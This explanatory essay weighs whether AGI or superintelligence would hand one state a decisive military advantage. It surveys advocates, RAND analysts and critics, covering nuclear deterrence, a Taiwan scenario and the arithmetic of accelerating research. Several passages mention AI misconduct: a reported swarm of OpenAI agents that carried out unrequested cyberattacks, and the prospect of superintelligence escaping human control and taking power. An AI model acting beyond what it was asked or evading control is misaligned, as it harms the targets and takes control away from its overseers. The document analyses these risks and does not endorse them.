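# Would Artificial General Intelligence Be the Decisive Military Technology? The National Security Argument Since 2023

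## What is the claim, and who makes it?

The claim is that the first state to have artificial general intelligence (AGI), or the more capable systems that might soon follow it, could defeat or coerce every other state, much as a sole owner of atomic bombs might have done. AGI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Since 2023, AI executives, think tank researchers and a commission that advises the US Congress have written on the subject, nearly always with the United States and China in mind. Their advice ranges from starting a government crash program to build AGI first to threatening sabotage against any state that tries to use AGI to dominate the others.

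### The basic terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. A state with AGI would have a huge, cheap skilled workforce, while one with superintelligence would have abilities that no rival could get by hiring or training people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that such systems might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs or fieldmice. Nobody knows when either will arrive. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 2,778 AI experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many researchers now expect this within a decade, and a few think AGI is already here.

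An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI doing AI research. AI systems help develop better training methods and chips, the next generation does the same work better, and the cycle repeats. How much a head start matters in a race depends on whether growth accelerates. If capability doubles every year, a rival following the same path one year behind always has half the leader's capability. If instead the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, the rival has half at the end of the first year but only about a fifth nine months later, even though it is still one year behind. This is why some authors think a small head start could become a very large one. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the process is already starting, and that it is the main reason AI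 has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026.

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the enemy that it would lose more than it gained. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. To preserve that ability, states hide missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers, where an attacker cannot count on finding them all. When both sides have second-strike capability, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction.

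In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The change applies across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). In US government documents written since then, "super intelligence" may mean any AI.

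### The claim as a chain of steps

In its strongest form, the claim is that a state that reaches superintelligence even a few months before its rivals could soon disarm any of them, including nuclear powers, with little loss to itself, and could then stop anyone from catching up. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this outlook the "dominance doctrine" in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and collect statements of it from its proponents. The argument depends on five premises.

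1. AGI speeds up military research. Millions of AI researchers working day and night get through decades of weapons development in a few years, all the more so if an intelligence explosion turns AGI into superintelligence.
2. The results reach the field. Factories produce the new weapons in quantity and armed forces learn to use them while the lead still exists.
3. Rivals can neither match nor counter them. They fail to copy or steal the technology in time, and they find no cheap way to blunt it.
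4. Nuclear weapons do not save the loser. The leader can destroy, disable or intercept the other side's nuclear forces before they do unacceptable damage.
5. The lead lasts. The leader forces other AI programs to stop, by threat or by attack, or simply keeps pulling ahead.

A chain like this is less likely to hold than any of its steps seems when read alone. Someone who gives every step a 70% chance, granted the steps before it, should give the whole chain about 17%. At 90% a step, the figure is 59%. Advocates have a good answer, which is that the steps are closely linked. AI that was good enough at research would also be good at designing factories, planning campaigns and predicting an enemy's next move, so if the first step holds in a strong form, the others are very likely to hold too. Much of the dispute is about whether production, military reform and the hunt for submarines are limited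 mainly by a shortage of intelligence, as this answer assumes, or by time, materials, testing, institutions or physics.

Even if a late step in the argument fails, AGI could also still give a state a serious military advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, distinguishes two levels of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue adversaries in many places while nuclear deterrence still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the leader's mercy. Only the monopoly is a decisive military advantage in the full sense, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including a nuclear-armed one, with losses the leader would accept. Evidence for new cyberweapons or better drones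 supports the claim that a state could gain subnuclear dominance, but further argument is needed to show that it could gain a strategic monopoly.

All five steps assume that the leader can control what it has built. According to Amadori and colleagues, this assumption separates those who believe in dominance from those who expect superintelligence to escape human control and end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will develop. Rendall and colleagues likewise argue, in the language of international relations, that a state with superintelligence might put itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but that the AI might take that place if the state lost control of it.

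### Where the idea came from

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Such an advantage is broader than a military one, and its holder could be a state, a company, or the AI itself. Bostrom asked whether the front-runner in a race to superintelligence would get far enough ahead to found a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

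AI became central to American defense planning for more practical reasons. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt, in 2018. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in AI and urged the Defense Department to be ready to use it widely by 2025. The commission was writing mainly about the machine learning of the time, which it expected to spread to every part of military work. After 2023, other authors combined the commission's urgency with Bostrom's much larger stakes.

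### The main texts since 2023

- June 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence would put its owner decades ahead in military technology and leave other armed forces, in words that Amadori and colleagues quote, "hopelessly outclassed".
- October 2024: Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* what he called an entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in AI, uses it for military superiority and draws other states in.
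- November 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended, as Rendall and colleagues report, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
- February 2025: Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organization RAND named the sudden arrival of a "wonder weapon", a single new weapon expected to decide a war or a rivalry by itself, as one of five national security problems that AGI might bring.
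- March 2025: Hendrycks and colleagues described Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a condition in which each great power deters a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.
- January 2026: Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, likened a conflict between a military that owned such AI and countries without an equivalent to "a war between humans and mice".
- June 2026: Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War.
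- September 2026: Amodei called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slower growth of AI capabilities that would not sacrifice the American lead.
- November 2026: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation to that end and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

These authors do not all mean the same technology. Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks and colleagues base their case on superintelligence. The Commission and the RAND researchers write about AGI, but RAND defines it more broadly than others do. *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Senate testimony drawn from the February paper, defines AGI as human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks, which includes superintelligence. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", or "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Arena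 Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* explains his term as what others might call AGI or even artificial superintelligence. His imagined country had the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners in January 2026, according to *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and by June he was assigning military tasks to a population of 100 million. The choice of term affects what counts as evidence. Proof that AI matches skilled people at nearly everything would show that AGI exists, but not whether anything far beyond it is close.

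The authors differ as much in how sure they are. Aschenbrenner came closest to stating the claim outright. He wrote that the advantage "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents", though he called a decisive lead of months only plausible. Amodei's comparison to mice assumes that one country's military owns all of the geniuses and other countries have nothing equivalent. A rival a few months behind would have something equivalent fairly soon, so the comparison fits a monopoly much better than a close race. His comparison to swordsmen covers a rival who has AI but lags, and there he allowed three years and wrote "could be".

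Hendrycks and colleagues treat dominance as a possibility. They write that a sole possessor of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs", but much of their argument would hold even if the comparison were false, because a state that merely fears a rival's breakthrough has a reason to attack first. RAND researchers make an even weaker claim. Mitre told the senators that AGI "might enable" a wonder weapon, such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not retaliate in kind. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd do not predict AGI, but they plan for it because they consider it technically credible and because a government that had assumed it away would have no ideas ready if it arrived. This reasoning supports preparing for AGI, but not the view that the first state to build it would win, and readers who cite RAND for that view overstate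 its claim.

Belief in dominance also does not settle what a government should do. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Amodei thought it essentially impossible to slow down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back. By 12 September he was asking for a slower pace. He changed his mind because of the speed of AI's self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had requested. He still aimed to keep democracies ahead. Others reject his version of that aim, the "entente". Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, considers it contrary to American security interests and reports that some people privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China".

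### Four objections

Critics have challenged this chain of reasoning at four points. One objection is that AGI would be slow to get from the laboratory to the battlefield because diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy or a military or from one state to others, takes time. Skeptics cited by Rendall and colleagues observe that even the most brilliant idea must go through procurement and production before it changes how anyone works or fights. Mitre made a related point to the Senate, saying that the history of military innovation suggests that adopting a new technology well matters more than being first to the breakthrough. If so, a state could develop AGI after a rival and still make better use of it.

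Under the normal technology view, even the sudden leap in research is doubtful. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, named the view in 2025. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, through slow adoption limited by institutions. Amadori and colleagues describe similar opinions under the label "replacement doctrine". Its adherents may expect AI to take over most human jobs, but they do not expect it to produce a military technology with which one actor could prevail over all the others. The wave of progress in 2026 that Amodei describes is evidence against the normal technology view's claims about the pace of AI research, but it is much weaker evidence about how quickly armies change.

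Countermeasures call into question the assumption that rivals have no answer. A defender does not always need to match the attacker's technology, since decoys, dispersal or jamming may be enough to make it ineffective. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived.

The remaining objection is nuclear deterrence. A state that can still destroy its enemy's cities is hard to coerce, however far behind it has fallen. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, defends this position in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Aschenbrenner and others imagine AI that tracks every submarine and mobile launcher, or a missile defense that lets nothing through. Fearon replies that the threatened state could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would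 struggle to overcome. Even if he is right, a government that wrongly believed its deterrent was about to fail might be quick to fire in a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues warn.

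## What would a decisive military advantage consist of?

Writers who call AGI or superintelligence militarily "decisive" may mean that its owner could win a conventional war with few losses, disarm a nuclear rival, coerce a rival without fighting, or keep its lead indefinitely. A state might be able to do one of these but not the others. Aschenbrenner's model of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition routed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. The coalition's technology let it win with few losses, but its earlier threat of war had not made Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait.

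### Who claims what

One form of decisive advantage would be the ability to win a conventional war easily. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give a military advantage as lopsided as the US-led coalition's over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Amodei imagines millions or billions of autonomous drones that could form "an unbeatable army". The subnuclear dominance that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would be an advantage of the same kind. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that knock out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones.

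**Disarming a nuclear rival.** Aschenbrenner also thinks superintelligence would probably let its owner "preemptively take out an adversary's nuclear deterrent". *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of racing to superintelligence, sets two conditions for a "decisive military advantage". Superintelligence must bring a very rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability, because rivals could keep pace with gradual improvement, and it must leave a nuclear power unable to credibly threaten retaliation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, likewise suggest that the leader may need a swift and very large lead, and they doubt that any state could easily get one.

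A decisive advantage might let a state coerce its rivals without fighting, which is how Aschenbrenner hopes to end the race. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would "offer a deal to China and other adversaries" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). The adversaries would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise of noninterference. He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that opposes the pursuit of such dominance, lists as an open question whether a state might prevail through propaganda and superhuman persuasion.

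**A lasting lead.** Aschenbrenner writes that a state months behind on AGI could be "permanently left behind". Amodei hoped in 2024 that democracies might turn their AI superiority into a "durable advantage" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", in which they keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that a race driven by the expectation of an "overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage" would itself endanger the United States. An advantage could easily be overwhelming without being enduring, and the evidence for the two is different.

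Some authors use "decisive" even more loosely. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted in the NonZero Newsletter, calls AI models "the decisive offensive and defensive tools in cyber space". He seems to mean that they matter more than other tools, which could be true even if no state could use them to defeat another.

### How to test each meaning

Each meaning makes different predictions, so a defense ministry could look for different signs of each.

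| Meaning | What to measure | The advantage falls short if |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap conventional victory | The leader's expected losses in people and equipment, and the time it needs to win | The war costs more than its aim is worth |
| Disarming a nuclear rival | The number of enemy warheads that survive and get through | The survivors could do damage the leader would not accept |
| Coercion without fighting | Whether the rival believes the threat, and also believes that giving in would end it | The rival refuses, or puts its forces on alert |
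| A lasting lead | The time before the rival rebuilds its forces or matches the leader's | The rival recovers before the leader has got what it wants |

Percentages are a fair measure of success in conventional war, where an air force that destroys 95% of an enemy's tanks has probably won the battle. They are misleading for a disarming strike, because destroying 99% of an arsenal of 500 warheads still leaves five.

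Coercion is the hardest to test in advance, since the result depends on what the rival's leaders think. Karl Mueller of RAND, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, regardless of what it can do. AI makes it harder for governments to agree on the facts. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI power the way one counts planes or missiles, so two governments may both expect to win. A country might also enter a crisis without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its networks. The leading country could remove the doubt by demonstrating its weapon, but that could reveal which flaw in the rival's computers it plans to use, and the rival could then fix the flaw.

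The military value of a lasting lead in AI depends less on how many months behind the rival is than on what difference those months make on the battlefield. The NonZero Newsletter cites an estimate that the United States is seven months ahead of China in AI. That lead could mean slightly better targeting software or a new class of weapon.

### RAND's five problems

The wonder weapon is the first of five problems that Mitre and Predd describe. The second is a systemic shift in power as militaries adopt AGI widely and some use it better than others. The third is that AGI might help people without expertise make dangerous weapons, and the fourth is that it might act on its own, beyond human control. The fifth is instability, since states that race for AGI, or fear that a rival is about to win, might start a war. Mitre also warned that progress on one problem can make another worse. His own advice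 to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" could increase instability if a rival mistook the search for preparation to attack.

In the second problem, a state could achieve military superiority without a breakthrough weapon. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report that Zachary Burdette contributed to, divides warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offense and defense. A state that gained a little in each might comfortably win a conventional war but still be far from able to disarm a nuclear power.

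### What the wonder weapons would have to do

Mitre and Predd's examples of wonder weapons are a disabling first cyber strike, superhuman planning, advanced autonomous weapons and "fog-of-war machines". The demands on them vary greatly.

To rule out a retaliatory cyberattack, Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would need to hit the computers of the enemy's hackers, their links to their commanders, and any access they had already hidden in the attacker's power grids and military networks. It would have to reach nearly all of these at once, before the enemy could disconnect what was left. If the enemy had 100 independent points of access and the strike had a 99% chance of closing each one, it would still miss at least one about 63% of the time. The attacker might accept that risk if the worst result were a blackout. But the enemy could still launch its missiles unless the strike also disabled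 their launch systems, and missing even one of those could lead to the destruction of a city.

Superhuman planning means forecasting how complicated operations will turn out and choosing the best one. Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a government on strategy. Such a planner would target the enemy's decisions and weak points, such as a supply route on which a whole front depends. It could be useful even if it were sometimes wrong, because commanders win wars with plans that are partly wrong. In a close fight, a planner that was right somewhat more often than the enemy's could help as much as many extra divisions, though it could not supply ships or shells that did not exist. Planning a disarming strike would be far harder. The planner would have to predict, almost without error, where the enemy's weapons were and whether frightened leaders would fire them, and if the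 enemy moved its launchers at random, there would be no pattern to learn.

Autonomous weapons would have to find and destroy tanks, ships, aircraft and air defenses faster than the enemy could replace them. Individual drones could be quite unreliable if there were enough of them. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a scenario from RAND's work on the four competitions in which 950 cheap drones beat a force of better ones. The result comes from Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War era. If every drone can fire at every enemy drone, a side's fighting strength equals the quality of its drones multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to shoot at. By this formula, 500 advanced drones would have to be about 3.6 times as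 effective as 950 simple ones to draw.

Real battles differ from the model because terrain and range keep many drones out of the fight. Still, a state with the best AI but few factories could lose to one with ordinary AI and many factories, so the advocates' case depends heavily on robots that build robots. Disarming a nuclear rival with drones is a separate and much harder task. Aschenbrenner suggests using mouse-sized machines to slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, but these would have to stay hidden until all of them were in place.

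*Military Deception*, a War on the Rocks article by Geist and Blumenthal (2019), describes fog-of-war machines as "automated deception planners" that would degrade what the enemy knows. They would target sensors, analysts and the software that sorts their data. One method is to add fake material to one's own radio traffic so that the enemy's AI has few genuine examples to learn from. A machine might need to confuse these targets for only a few hours to hide a conventional attack, but to cover a disarming strike it would have to fool satellites, radars and human observers all at once, until it was too late for the enemy to launch anything.

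These machines might help the weaker side more. Hendrycks and colleagues list them among the weapons that could erode mutual assured destruction. But a state that fears a disarming strike can use deception too, and its job is easier because it only has to leave the attacker unsure where a few of its launchers are. Geist and Blumenthal think the technologies of misdirection have the advantage, contrary to American planners' old hope that AI would let them see the whole battlefield.

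### A dispute over Taiwan

Suppose the United States has a clear lead in military AI and China invades Taiwan, sending its fleet across at least 80 miles of open sea. American and Taiwanese drones sink 80 of every 100 landing ships in the first week, the defenders lose a few hundred people, and the invasion fails. Amodei thinks drones would likely be key to defending the island, and in this imagined war they are decisive in the conventional sense. But China's nuclear missiles all survive. If Washington then demanded that China close its AI laboratories, Beijing could refuse, protected by much the same nuclear deterrent as before the war.

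Suppose instead that China sends coast guard ships to stop cargo vessels bound for Taiwan and turn some of them back. The drones could sink these ships too, but the United States would have to fire first, over what Beijing would call customs inspections. It could threaten to escalate, for example by attacking the Chinese mainland. But Katzke and Futerman observe that although the United States might win an all-out war with China, it would not risk losing a major American city to do so. Chinese leaders can work this out, so an advantage that could destroy an invasion fleet in a week might not make them withdraw a few dozen patrol boats.

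China could also have the lead. RAND researchers expect that in a war over Taiwan, the United States would rely on large, mostly unarmed supply ships with civilian crews, which are easy to spot and attack. With better sensors and drones, China might sink enough of them to leave Taiwan's defenders short of fuel and ammunition. It would then win the dispute without attacking any American nuclear weapons or having a decisive advantage over the United States as a whole.

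Timing matters in every version of a decisive advantage. If China needed five years to replace its lost landing ships but closed the AI gap in three, it could attempt another invasion on better terms. A lead in the laboratory would not help Taiwan if the island fell before the new drones left the factory.

### Why political aims matter

Most wars are limited, meaning that governments commit only part of their strength to a particular aim and give up when the losses become too great. The United States could have done far more damage in Afghanistan, but that would not have produced what it wanted, a friendly government that could survive on its own. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of AI chips, so a victory that wrecked its factories could destroy a large part of what the winner had fought for.

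Advocates can answer that superintelligence would make long wars easier to sustain. Governments lose patience with such wars because soldiers die and money runs out, and a robot army might avoid both. Occupation could also require few soldiers, since Amodei warns that drones could suppress dissent by following every citizen around. But suppressing dissent this way would defeat the purpose of a war fought for democracy. Robots also would not help against an enemy that could still retaliate. Fearon argues that even a state with massive economic and conventional advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

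The advocates care most about stopping a rival's AI program. Destruction might achieve this, though it would not build a friendly government. A leader could bomb China's data centers without having to govern the country. That might not be enough, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves open whether destroying a rival's nuclear and AI arsenals would give the leader a decisive advantage. The rival would still have its engineers, and it could build new data centers unless the leader kept watching and was willing to attack again.

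## How is superintelligence supposed to put one military decades ahead?

Aschenbrenner argues that AI would speed up AI research first and then every other kind of research, including weapons research. A country whose laboratories made ten years of progress each year would soon have weapons that its rivals had not begun to design. He explains the source of this speedup in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and applies the argument to war in a later chapter.

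### From automated researchers to robot factories

The process starts with AI that can do an AI researcher's job. Aschenbrenner describes the job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, testing them in experiments and interpreting the results. All of this happens on computers, so the AI doesn't need a robot body or have to wait for cells to grow in a lab. Once one AI can do the job, a company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Aschenbrenner forecast how many chips AI companies would have by 2027 and assumed that people think at about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a minute. He estimated that those chips could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers working day and night, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory when he wrote in 2024.

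He assumes that a millionfold increase in research effort would make progress only ten times faster, because the automated researchers would have to share a limited number of chips for their experiments. He considers this the most important bottleneck, but he thinks the AIs could get at least ten times as much out of each chip. They would catch bugs before an experiment started, use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, and skip experiments whose outcome they could guess. He estimates that people make AI algorithms about three times as efficient every year. Ten years of such progress in one year would let a chip do the work of 100,000 chips. This intelligence explosion might turn AGI into superintelligence in less than a year.

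Aschenbrenner reports a good objection from a friend, James Bradbury. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, yet they contribute little to the most advanced models, apparently because they lack chips. A hundred million automated researchers might also spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems, do not know what the companies know and cannot think at ten or a hundred times human speed. This explains why academics are a poor comparison, but not how far thinking can replace experiments. His tenfold figure is a judgment, as he acknowledges.

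In *Situational Awareness*, superintelligence then speeds up research in every other field, and billions of automated scientists and engineers take military technology through a century of progress in less than a decade. In Aschenbrenner's example, twentieth-century armies moving at that speed would have gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later, and to stealth and precision weapons a couple of years after that. Fighting a military with pre-superintelligence weapons, he writes, would be like "21st century militaries fighting a 19th century brigade of horses and bayonets". Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also describes "a century in a decade", illustrated with the discoveries made between 1925 and 2025.

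Finally, robots would let the leader build far more weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks robotics is mainly a software problem that automated researchers would probably solve. Factories would first use human workers directed by AI, then only robots, some of which would build more factories. He considers growth of 30% a year or more possible. At 30%, an economy becomes nearly 14 times as large in a decade, while one growing at 3% becomes about a third larger. The leader could then build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, as well as billions of drones. He allows that robotics might delay this by a few years, since people would have to test the robots in the physical world and build the first ones without robot labor.

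### Amodei's country of geniuses

Amodei reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 by counting workers. Of the 100 million geniuses in his virtual country, he assigned 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science, and left the other half for purposes he did not name. He did not say how much this would speed up weapons research. Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times the progress, because they duplicate each other's work and wait for the same equipment.

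He compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. If 500 years separate the two armies, the leader must progress at almost 170 times the normal rate to open such a gap in three years. This reading is harsh, since weapons changed slowly for much of that time and an army of 1845 would also have lost to the Marines. But even a gap of 100 years would require about 34 times the normal rate, more than three times Aschenbrenner's figure for AI research. The comparison is best read as an illustration of how helpless the loser might be, rather than an estimate of the gap in years.

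### The arithmetic of a lead

If the leader's research runs at *a* times the normal rate for *L* years before the rival starts to match it, the leader makes *aL* years of ordinary progress in that time and the rival makes *L*. The gap between them is then (*a* − 1)*L* years.

| Speed of the leader's research | Gap after 3 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
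| 2 times normal | 0.25 years | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3 times normal | 0.5 years | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| 10 times normal | 2.25 years | 9 years | 18 years | 27 years |
| 30 times normal | 7.25 years | 29 years | 58 years | 87 years |

Aschenbrenner's standard for a decisive lead is the Gulf War, in which he thinks the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. A leader doing research at ten times the normal speed would need 2.2 to 3.3 years to open that gap over a rival working at normal speed, which fits the upper end of his claim that a lead of one to three years would be enough. A lead of one year would require research at 21 to 31 times the normal speed, and a lead of three months would require at least 81 times. His suggestion that a few months could be decisive therefore rests on a different argument, that months might separate roughly human-level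 AI from much smarter AI, which might disable the enemy's forces by hacking before anyone had built a new weapon.

His comparison to horses and bayonets would take even longer to become accurate. A military advancing at ten times normal speed would need about 11 years to get 100 years ahead of a rival advancing at normal speed. The comparison could fit a country that never gets superintelligence, but it exaggerates how far behind a country would be if it got superintelligence two years late.

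The formula also assumes that the rival gets no help from AI until it catches up. More realistically, the rival would have AI a little worse than the leader's. If the leader's research ran at ten times the normal speed and the rival's at five, a two-year lead would produce a gap of 10 years instead of 18. With a lead of seven months, one estimate of the current American lead over China, the gap would be about three years. Since the leader's research would hardly reach ten times normal speed overnight, *a* should be the average over the whole period.

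Once its own research runs at ten times the normal speed, a rival that is 18 years of progress behind needs only 1.8 years to reach the leader's current position. The gap stays at 18 years of progress as long as the leader keeps advancing at the same pace. But if the leader runs into a limit of physics, or into problems that even superintelligence finds hard, the rival could catch up in about two years. The leader would have to use its advantage before then or find some way to hold the rival back.

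Slow robots would delay the gap more than they would shrink it. Suppose superintelligence speeds up weapons research threefold at first, and tenfold after three years, when robots can do the building and testing. A rival that gets both superintelligence and the robots two years later would be four years of progress behind at the end of the second year, and 18 years behind at the end of the fifth. The three-year delay could matter a great deal, because the rival could use it to steal the robot designs or prepare a defense.

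How much a lead of a given number of years matters also depends on the technology. The US Air Force still flies the B-52 bomber, which first flew in 1952, so a country two decades behind in bomber airframes might be at little disadvantage. It could lose a war, however, if the electronics inside its bombers were that far behind.

### How fast is AI research now?

The best measurement of *a* so far comes from AI research itself, where Aschenbrenner expects the speed-up to begin. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's work for 11 weeks in 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.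 METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasons.

This is a good result for Aschenbrenner. In 2024 he suggested that AI would speed up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, by three times or more a year later, and by ten times or more the year after that. The first stage has arrived on time. METR also found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, although Anthropic redacted that analysis too. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.)

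A doubling of AI progress may reflect a much larger increase in research labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's figure. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more chips, so to double overall progress the search for better algorithms had to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra assumes that labor and experiments contribute equally to this search, so with the same chips, doubling its speed takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Since each new idea is also harder to find than the last, she arrives at a tenfold increase in labor, with much uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put the increase at about twelvefold.

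If Cotra is right, a tenfold increase in labor has merely doubled the pace of progress, in a field where experiments need only computers. This suggests that *a* can't be inferred directly from the number of automated scientists. Cotra's estimate is still compatible with Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he expects a tenfold speed-up from about a million times the effort. By Cotra's square-root rule, a millionfold increase in labor would make the search for better algorithms a thousand times as fast, so Aschenbrenner's forecast leaves a wide margin for bottlenecks.

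Many forecasters now expect a further jump soon. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote in Defense One, which covers the US military, that experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027. According to a statement reprinted by Clark and signed by leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among others, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research but find it hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

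### How much of weapons research is thinking?

Aschenbrenner expects AI research to speed up first because researchers can do all of it on computers. The pace of AI research is therefore a poor guide to the pace of weapons research, much of which happens in workshops, on test ranges and at sea. Some military work resembles AI research because engineers can write new jamming software, malware or a program that recognizes tanks in a morning and test it that afternoon. To develop a jet engine, however, they have to cast the parts, run the engine until something breaks, find out why and cast new parts. A sensor for finding submarines has to be tested at sea, and its designers need to know what the enemy's submarines sound like, which they cannot deduce.

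A hypothetical missile program takes ten years. Engineers spend four of these on design, calculation and software, and six on building prototypes, testing them and waiting for parts. If AI reduced the first four years to almost nothing, the program would take six years and *a* would be about 1.7. If better designs also halved the other six years, the program would take three years and *a* would be 3.3. Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed would require finishing the whole program in one year. Kwa, a researcher at METR, has applied similar reasoning to AI companies. He argues that if half of the work is not coding and nothing can replace it, even infinitely fast coding can at most double the output. Others at METR disagree with his model.

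Much therefore depends on whether thinking can replace testing. Under Cotra's rule it partly can, and a hundred times as much thinking with the same test ranges would give ten times the progress. Under Kwa's strict limit, extra thinking soon stops helping. American experience with nuclear weapons offers some support for both views. The United States has not exploded a nuclear warhead since 1992 and relies on computer simulations and laboratory experiments to check that its arsenal still works. But the simulations draw on data from more than 1,000 earlier explosions and mostly model designs that engineers already understood. Simulation would be less trustworthy for the completely new kinds of weapon that Aschenbrenner considers most important, because there would be no earlier test results to check it against.

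Rules cause some of the delay. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he thinks AI simulation could soon replace some of the slow and expensive experiments involved. A government that believed it was in a race for survival could waive many of its own rules on weapons, test around the clock and build more ranges. It would still have to wait for a metal part to crack under repeated stress, although engineers can shorten such tests by increasing the load.

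Weapons research also uses knowledge that nobody has written down. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an early critique of Aschenbrenner, made this point about expertise in general. His main argument was that language models cannot do the reasoning that AI research requires, and METR's findings at Anthropic are strong evidence against it. His point about unwritten knowledge has held up better, and it applies especially to skills like a welder's ability to hear that a seam is bad. AI could learn such skills, but it would need sensors in the workshop and time to observe the work.

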